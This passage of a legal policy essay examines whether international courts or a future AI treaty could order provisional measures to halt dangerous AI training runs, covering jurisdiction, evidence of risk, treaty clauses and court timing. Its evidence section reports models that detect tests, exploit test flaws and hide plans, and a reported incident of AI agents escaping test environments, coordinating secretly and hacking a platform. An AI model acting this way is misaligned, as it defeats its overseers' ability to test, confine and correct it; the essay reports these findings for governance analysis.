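A treaty would be a firmer basis than custom. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, drafted the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed that day (Eunews, 2024). Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* did not list China as a signatory at the end of June 2026.

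The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. Signing the convention does not oblige the United States to carry out its duties unless the country also ratifies it.

Even for its parties, the convention is poorly suited to restraining a training run. It aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Druzin and colleagues criticise it for not addressing extinction. Article 3 excludes national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with those values. An applicant could argue that a run producing an uncontrollable model falls within the exception for testing, but most people would say that testing happens after or alongside training.

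The dispute clause, Article 29, requires parties to settle their differences by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the conference of the parties. It does not let one party take another to court without the other's consent. An applicant that could prove a clear breach would still be limited to talks, and a developer might finish its training run while they continued.

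### No court for the main host states

The United States accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction in 1946 and withdrew in 1985, after the court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. The People's Republic of China has never accepted it. Both have also rejected automatic ICJ jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention, the basis for The Gambia's case against Myanmar. An international court could hear a claim about a training run in either country only if that country consented or another treaty gave the court jurisdiction.

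The Marshall Islands met this obstacle when it went to court over another danger to everyone, nuclear weapons. In 2014 it filed claims at the ICJ against nine nuclear-armed states, alleging that they had failed to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The other six, including the United States and China, did not consent, so the cases against them never began. In 2016 the ICJ dismissed the remaining three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

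Britain still accepts ICJ jurisdiction, with exceptions, and it is home to Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers. But since 2017 it has excluded claims unless the other state gives it six months' written notice. A developer could start and finish a training run in that time.

The UN Security Council could bind every state if it found a threat to peace, but the United States and China have vetoes. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, but the court could not order provisional measures while preparing the opinion. The European Court of Human Rights can order interim measures against its members, including Britain and France. In 2024, however, it refused to hear a climate complaint by young Portuguese applicants against 32 other countries because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. It would probably also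 refuse to hear people abroad who feared a British training run.

The host state's courts have power over the developer itself. In the United States, though, the Supreme Court made early orders harder to obtain in 2008, when it held in a case about naval sonar's harm to whales that an applicant must show that irreparable injury is likely, not just possible. ITLOS had accepted much less in the Straits of Johor case. American federal courts also require claimants to show a concrete injury of their own, so it is difficult to sue over a danger that everyone shares and that may never materialise.

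A court can consider the severity of the harm only if it has jurisdiction to hear the case. Sea Lion suggests that judges would not find a way round this requirement even if the danger were grave, since Argentina's environmental claim also failed on jurisdiction. The requirement is the strongest objection to the analogy as the law stands, and no evidence about AI would answer it.

### A data centre's heat and carbon

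Article 290 itself might apply to AI indirectly, through data centres' emissions. ITLOS has found that greenhouse gases can pollute the marine environment, and data centres use a lot of electricity. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* applies the law on cross-border harm to their carbon emissions and water use, with data on 247 projects announced between 2018 and 2025. China is a party to UNCLOS. It has excluded some disputes from compulsory settlement, such as those about sea boundaries and military activities, but these exclusions would not cover ordinary pollution from a commercial data centre.

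The carbon dioxide emissions from training an AI model would be far too small for a court to call them serious harm to the marine environment. A data centre that drew one gigawatt from gas-fired power stations for four months would cause about 1.2 million tonnes of emissions. On the IPCC's estimate of the warming effect of carbon dioxide, this would warm the planet by roughly half a millionth of a degree.

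Heat from data centres is a better target for provisional measures. Suppose a coastal data centre pumped warm cooling water over a coral reef and the coral began to die. UNCLOS's definition of pollution includes energy, so the discharge could qualify, and destroying the reef might well be serious harm. A court could order the host state to stop the discharge.

A developer ordered to stop damaging a reef could build a cooling tower and carry on training. The order would not reduce any danger from the model itself. Training the same model with solar power and without seawater cooling would be just as dangerous, while training a harmless weather model next to the reef would have to stop. To prevent harm from the model, a court would need to rely on a duty that concerned the model.

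### The evidence on AI risk

Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, opponents went to court in the United States and Europe because they feared it would create black holes that would swallow the Earth. They lost every case. In 2010 Germany's constitutional court held that a complainant had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the feared damage, however great that damage might be. Otherwise, anyone could stop research by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome.

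A state that asked for an order against a training run would have much better evidence than the collider's opponents had. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. AI developers have no comparable natural record to cite, and some of the most useful evidence against them comes from their own documents.

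The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, finds that capabilities that could undermine human control have improved in tests. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and some exploit flaws in tests to score well and learn to hide their plans to do so. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The limitations Anthropic lists for its assessment include that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and that dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow.

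Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, outside reviewers at METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI, broadly accepted Anthropic's ratings in their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the misalignment risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and training to make the models behave well. They worked only from Anthropic's own account, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything.

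METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise. METR found that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

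A developer's own decisions could also become evidence. If a company shelved a finished model because it failed internal safety tests, an applicant could cite this as proof that the company had trained a model it did not consider safe enough to release, and the company could reply that the decision showed its checks had worked.

The host state would quote many of the same sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is still too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies will lead to a loss of control. Nobody has shown that a particular training run would cause a catastrophe, and the reviewers who looked most closely at Anthropic's models called the risk low.

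Progress may also be slower than the applicant fears. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary of the same review, it could slow or plateau before 2030. A host state could use this to argue that the danger was not imminent. But that argument would be weaker if the state's own expert witness expected slow progress and still saw a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert within two years. If the case took three years, this could happen before the judgment.

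Whether a low probability of harm justifies an order depends on how low it is and how severe the harm would be. One chance in 500 of an oil blowout may be too little to justify a ban on drilling. If a training run had the same chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected toll would be 16 million deaths, and most people would want a court to stop the run. But even one chance in a million gives an expected toll of 8,000, and an applicant could always name some tiny probability. Wolfrum made a similar objection to Ireland's use of precaution in 2001. Severity can lower the probability a court requires, but the applicant still has to support the probability it claims with evidence.

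The METR reviews offer little reassurance about future models. If the risk was low mainly because the models could do relatively little, that reason does not carry over to a training run intended to produce a much more capable model. Tests on the old model cannot establish whether the new one is safe or dangerous.

The existing evidence would therefore support mild measures better than a halt. A court with jurisdiction over an AI dispute could call in independent experts, as ITLOS did in the Straits of Johor case, and require them to test the unfinished model and report before training continued beyond an agreed point. To stop the run altogether, the court should want evidence about that run, such as test results showing that the unfinished model deceived its developers or escaped their restrictions.

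The developer would hold most of that evidence. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate because publishing the evidence could increase the danger the court was trying to prevent.

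Courts can protect confidential information. According to the ITLOS order in the Sea Lion case, Britain redacted one commercially sensitive figure from a witness statement, and Argentina did not object. Withholding most of the technical evidence would be much harder to accept, because the applicant could not respond to evidence it had not seen. The judges could let independent experts inspect the material in private. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Without such methods, even experts with complete access might disagree.

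### Whether another developer would finish first

An order binds the states in the case. If it stopped one company's training run, a competitor abroad could continue, or the company could move the work to another country's data centres. In the climate case, stopping one state's emissions would reduce the total, but stopping one training run might not reduce the danger if another developer soon produced an equally dangerous model.

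Developers use this reasoning themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a careful company has far more influence over the rest of the industry if it stays at the frontier.

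Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument could still be right. Suppose a careful company would finish a powerful model in March, and a less careful competitor in another country would finish a similar one in September. If a court stopped the careful company for three years, the order would delay the danger by six months and the less careful company would have the first such model.

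A shorter order might avoid this. If the judges stopped the run for three months while experts tested the company's safeguards, the company would finish in June, still ahead of its competitor and perhaps with better safeguards. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can pause and resume without starting again. The company would lose three months' use of very expensive chips, and its customers would wait longer for the new model. A court could weigh these losses and delays against the danger, much as ITLOS might have weighed a short suspension in Area D.

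A three-month delay would help only if the developer could fix the problem in that time. If nobody knew how to control the model being trained, finishing in June would be no safer than finishing in March, and a useful order would have to cover every developer near the same stage. Some coordination may be possible, since Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety, and that some industry leaders favour slowing development more widely. But a company can reverse a voluntary slowdown, and two American companies cannot commit a Chinese company to slowing down.

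In the tuna order, ITLOS could limit only the catches of Australia, Japan and New Zealand, although boats from elsewhere were also catching the fish. It urged the three states to seek agreement with the others. The limits were still worthwhile because leaving 2,000 more tonnes of tuna in the sea helps the stock even if someone else overfishes. Restraint by most AI developers would be worth much less if the one that continued could cause the whole catastrophe. To prevent that, a court would need jurisdiction over every state where a developer could complete a training run that dangerous, including the United States and China.

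## How an AI treaty could word and apply such a ground

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries joined a treaty on advanced AI. Each state would have to supervise dangerous training runs on its territory, and a court would decide disputes about that duty. The court would also need a power to act before judgment. A clause modelled on Article 290 of UNCLOS might read:

> At the request of a party, the Court may order provisional measures to preserve the rights of the parties to the dispute. It may also order them to prevent mass loss of life or a lasting loss of human control over an AI system, whether or not the requesting party's own rights are in danger.

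The final words would make the second ground explicitly independent of the parties' rights, whereas UNCLOS implies this only through the word "or".

### What the clause should protect

Human life is the obvious thing to protect, and judges would not have to debate its value. But the court would have to act near the start of a long chain of events leading to any deaths, when the host state could truthfully say that training a model kills nobody. The clause also needs to specify "mass" loss of life, because otherwise a state could ask an international court to stop the training of driverless-car software on the ground that the cars might crash, a danger that national regulators can handle.

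"Public safety" would be too broad. It could cover online fraud, power cuts and riots that began with a fake video. A government could even claim that a foreign chatbot endangered public safety by answering questions about the country's leaders.

Human control of AI is closer to what a training run puts at risk. People can also lose control of a system before anyone dies, when an order might still help. Control is hard to define, since in one sense nobody fully controls a model whose inner workings its developers cannot read. A treaty could define it as the ability of the people responsible for a system to confine it, correct it and shut it down.

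Even then, the clause should not cover every escape. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was serious, but the loss of control is not lasting if a developer can find its agents and shut them down within days. The incident would still be good evidence against that developer's next training run.

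### How much danger is enough

Mass loss of life is serious by any definition, so the drafters could concentrate on how strong the evidence must be. If the treaty required only a possibility of harm, every request would succeed, but if it required harm to be likely, the court could almost never act against a new kind of model, because there would be no record from which to estimate the odds.

"Credible evidence" is a workable middle standard. The applicant would have to point to facts about the run or others like it, such as alarming test results or the lack of any plan for containing the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft treaty, already uses this standard. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction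 from AI. Under the draft, credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, can justify sabotage or even military strikes as a last resort. A temporary court order is a milder step, so it would be strange to require stronger evidence for one.

The treaty should also exempt small training runs, so that training a weather model, for example, doesn't lead to a court case. Size is usually measured by the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Scher and colleagues would exempt runs below 10²² operations. They use size as the test because it is easy to define in advance, and nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

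Any fixed limit on operations goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could match the result of today's run of 10²⁴ operations with about 4 × 10²². The treaty should therefore let an expert body adjust the limit between meetings of governments.

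### Who may ask, and who supplies the science

The treaty should state that any party can request provisional measures. Otherwise, an uninjured state would have to argue about its standing while the training run continued. But some governments would request measures for the wrong reasons. If a country's leading AI company were six months behind a foreign competitor, its government could gain a great deal by delaying that competitor.

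The treaty could discourage weak requests by making an applicant accept the same limits it seeks for another state. ITLOS ordered Australia and New Zealand, which had brought the tuna case against Japan, to keep to their own catch limits too. But a state with no large training runs of its own would give up nothing, so the court would also need to be able to dismiss a weak request within days.

The court could also be allowed to act on its own initiative, as arbitrators under the Antarctic protocol apparently can. But judges who start a case may not look impartial when they decide it. It would be better to let the treaty's expert body request provisional measures, much as the Seabed Authority's commission can recommend emergency orders. Employees who thought their company was hiding a danger could take their evidence to those experts. Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation against such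 whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

The expert body should exist before any dispute begins. In the tuna and Johor cases, each side brought its own scientists, and the judges could not choose between them. An AI case would be more lopsided, because the developer would have the model and the applicant might have only press reports. Scher and colleagues would require states to report each run above the lower limit before it starts and to include all the training code and data. Inspectors could examine this material but not take it away, and the expert body could demand saved copies of the model during training. If a court's experts had that access, they would already be familiar with the run when a case was filed.

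The United States and China would each suspect experts the other chose. The draft requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. That is fair, but the inspected state could stall by withholding its approval. Governments should therefore agree on a list of inspectors in advance and lose the right to object to them once a case has begun.

### From disclosure to a full stop

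ITLOS has tended to accept weaker evidence for milder measures, though it has never stated this as a rule. An AI treaty could state it explicitly. The time limits in this table are only illustrations.

| Order | What the host state must ensure | Evidence the court should want | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer shows the court's experts its training plan, test results and incident reports | A credible reason to suspect danger | 30 days |
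| Testing | The experts test saved copies of the model at agreed points in the run | A gap in the developer's own tests | 60 days |
| Freeze | Nobody starts a new run above a set size, but existing runs continue | Evidence that runs of this kind are dangerous | 90 days |
| Full stop | Developers pause existing runs too | Dangerous results from the run itself, or a refusal to allow tests | 30 days |

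A freeze costs developers less than a full stop because they can finish the runs they have already paid for, but it also lets them finish a dangerous run that is nearly complete. Neither order should cover models already in service, because hospitals or power companies may depend on them and a sudden shutdown could cause harm.

An order against one developer may only help its competitors. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's technical body pause "a training run or class of training runs", and a court would need a similar power. After hearing the governments concerned, the court could extend an order to every treaty party hosting a comparable run, including those not involved in the original case.

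Measures under Article 290 normally last until the final decision. If that took three years, a very long time in AI, a halt might continue after the danger had passed, and the company might fail before it ended. An AI treaty could instead give each order an expiry date, so that the applicant and the experts would have to justify each renewal with new evidence. A developer might obstruct the tests and wait for the order to lapse, so time should not count towards the expiry date while the host state fails to provide access.

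Compensation is the hardest of these choices. If a court stops a run for 30 days and the experts find nothing wrong, the developer has lost several hundred million dollars through no fault of its own. Judge Lucky's idea is that an applicant should promise to pay if the court later withdraws its measures, but this would stop most small states from asking for measures.

A fund to which all parties contributed would suit a common-interest ground better. It could pay for idle chips and wages but not lost profits, which are easy to exaggerate. The fund could pay for every halt unless the developer had hidden evidence, and recover the money from any state that had requested a halt in bad faith. The treaty should not make payment depend on whether the fear was "unfounded", because a run with a one in ten chance of disaster was still dangerous even if it turned out well.

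### What the published drafts provide

Writers have been drafting AI treaties since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) focuses more on engineering and describes a "Compute Pause Button", which would block training runs above a critical size by controlling who can get the chips or how the chips work.

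The most far-reaching proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, exceeded about fourfold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. If monitoring revealed worrying behaviour, the technical body could pause a run, with no time limit, until it thought continuing was safe. Emergency changes to the size limits, by contrast, would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved them.

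The draft sends disputes to the Executive Council instead of a court. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the council can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Scher and colleagues chose these short deadlines so that governments would wait for a ruling before resorting to sabotage or force.

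The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. This favours caution before a run starts, because either country's inspectors can refuse approval, but it favours the developer once the run is under way, because the host state can veto a pause. Other states, such as Kenya or Norway, could complain but could not obtain a decision that either power opposed.

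A court would remove that veto and have to give reasons, but it would be slower than the council. A treaty could use both, with the technical body pausing a run for a few days and the court deciding whether the pause should continue. This would matter most under a treaty that permitted large runs on conditions. Under a ban like this one, the host state would already be in breach, so the parties would have much less to argue about in court.

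All these plans depend on verification. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals rely on tools that do not yet exist in usable form, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. For now, a court would have to rely largely on inspectors inside the data centre. Scher and colleagues would also start with inspectors, and would prohibit clusters of more than about 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites.

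### Government positions in late 2026

Governments are much further from agreement than these drafts assume. The United States is the clearest opponent of binding international rules. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, on 23 September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation reported. On 19 November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

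China has been more open to common rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. President Xi called for cooperation on safety in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But China's support for oversight does not mean it would let foreign judges stop a Chinese training run. The two countries did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents.

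Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) in September. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China did not sign. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described the document as a call for binding government oversight, but it asks states only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. A meeting of governments cannot by itself stop a training run. The call also proposes mandatory testing before companies deploy their models, but this testing may come after training has finished.

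At the UN General Assembly on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, but he thought it "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework. Britain hopes to broker a global agreement through its presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 9 November governments and leading AI companies promised to check their strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another to serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026).

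Disclosure and testing orders are closest to what these governments already support. Balakrishnan also asked for "mechanisms to intervene" when autonomous systems misbehave, and those mechanisms could eventually include short halts. Even with these measures, a treaty would not be effective without the United States.

### A training run that starts in 30 days

Suppose an AI treaty is in force. A company announces a 120-day training run that will begin in 30 days, and the same day a foreign government asks the court to stop it. The run will end 150 days after the request, so if the main case takes three years, only an interim order could prevent the model's creation.

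The table applies ITLOS's speed in nine earlier cases to this run.

| Case | Request | Order | Days | Stage of the invented run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOX plant | 9 November 2001 | 3 December 2001 | 24 | 6 days before the start |
| Southern bluefin tuna | 30 July 1999 | 27 August 1999 | 28 | 2 days before the start |
| M/V Louisa | 24 November 2010 | 23 December 2010 | 29 | 1 day before the start |
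| Straits of Johor | 5 September 2003 | 8 October 2003 | 33 | 3 days in |
| Italian marines | 21 July 2015 | 24 August 2015 | 34 | 4 days in |
| NORI | 5 June 2026 | 18 July 2026 | 43 | 13 days in |
| Sea Lion | 13 October 2026 | 28 November 2026 | 46 | 16 days in |
| M/V Saiga (No. 2) | 13 January 1998 | 11 March 1998 | 57 | 27 days in |
| Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire | 27 February 2015 | 25 April 2015 | 57 | 27 days in |

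The order would have come before the run began in only three of the nine cases. At the speed of the Sea Lion case, the developer would have completed 13% of the run. A developer that already had its chips and data in place might start sooner, three days after the request, and be 36% of the way through by day 46.

A president's call for restraint would help if it came quickly enough. It came 15 days after the request in the Sea Lion case and 24 days after the one in NORI's. A call at either pace would come before a developer that planned to start on day 30, but too late to stop one that started on day three. It is also unclear whether a state must obey such a call.

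The treaty could therefore impose a standstill from the day of the request. If the training run had not begun, nobody could start it until the court ruled, unless a single judge lifted the standstill after hearing the host state within five days. With an order on day 46, this would delay an honest developer by only 16 days, since it had not planned to start before day 30. There would also be no half-trained model to steal or move abroad. If the run was already under way, each day of standstill would be a day of training lost, so the judge should have to approve the standstill first.

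A court could also work faster. In the Sea Lion case, ITLOS opened its hearing 28 days after the request and made its order 17 days after the hearing closed. In 2003, the MOX arbitrators decided Ireland's second request in eight days because they already knew the case. An AI court whose experts had followed the run since its registration might decide about as quickly.

### The break-even probability

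A simple calculation shows how likely a disaster must be for a pause to be worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that the run causes the disaster if nobody intervenes, *H* the harm it would do, *C* the cost of the pause and *r* the share of the risk that the pause removes. Without a pause, the expected loss is *pH*. With one, it is (1 − *r*)*pH* + *C*. The two are equal when

*p* = *C* / (*rH*).

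If the probability is higher than this, the pause is worth having.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 90-day pause costs $2 billion, including the delay to whatever good the model would do, and that the feared disaster would kill ten million people. If each life counts as $5 million, the harm is $50 trillion. If testing during the pause would remove a fifth of the risk, the break-even probability is $2 billion divided by $10 trillion, or one in 5,000. If it would remove only a fiftieth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to one in 500. If the pause also costs $20 billion instead of $2 billion, the break-even probability is one in 50.

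The result depends as much on *r* as on the size of the disaster. If a competitor would finish an equally dangerous model on the same date, *r* may be close to zero, in which case the pause is unjustified at almost any probability of disaster. If the competitor were more careless, *r* could be negative.

Courts do not usually reason this way. In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner proposed weighing the harm from wrongly refusing an early order against the harm from wrongly granting it, each multiplied by its probability. Most judges have continued to weigh these harms in words rather than numbers. With a formula, they would have to put a monetary value on human life and defend it to the losing side, and the two governments' experts would supply very different values of *p*. A state that has broken no rule also has a right to carry on, even if a calculation suggests that others would be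 better off if it stopped. Posner's probability concerned who would win the case. The break-even formula does not include that probability, so a court using it could stop a lawful run.

It also treats *p* as known. Suppose experts put it at one in 1,000 when the true figure is one in 100,000. With the first set of invented numbers, the court would order a pause that cost twenty times what it was worth. Underestimating *p* could do far more harm, which is a reason to act without certainty, but the court would still need some way to tell a careful estimate from a guess.

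Misuse makes such errors more likely. A rival government would want a pause because it sets the developer back, so it has most reason to complain when a delay would hurt the developer most, however dangerous the training run is. The runs that judges see would therefore be a biased sample, and judges should be more sceptical of a competitor's figures than of those from the treaty's own experts.

Poor verification reduces *r*. If there is a one-in-four chance that the developer secretly continues the run elsewhere, a pause that would have removed 20% of the risk removes only 15% on average, and the break-even probability rises from one in 5,000 to one in 3,750. The change is modest, but a developer that hid its run might also drop its safety tests, and the order could then increase the risk.
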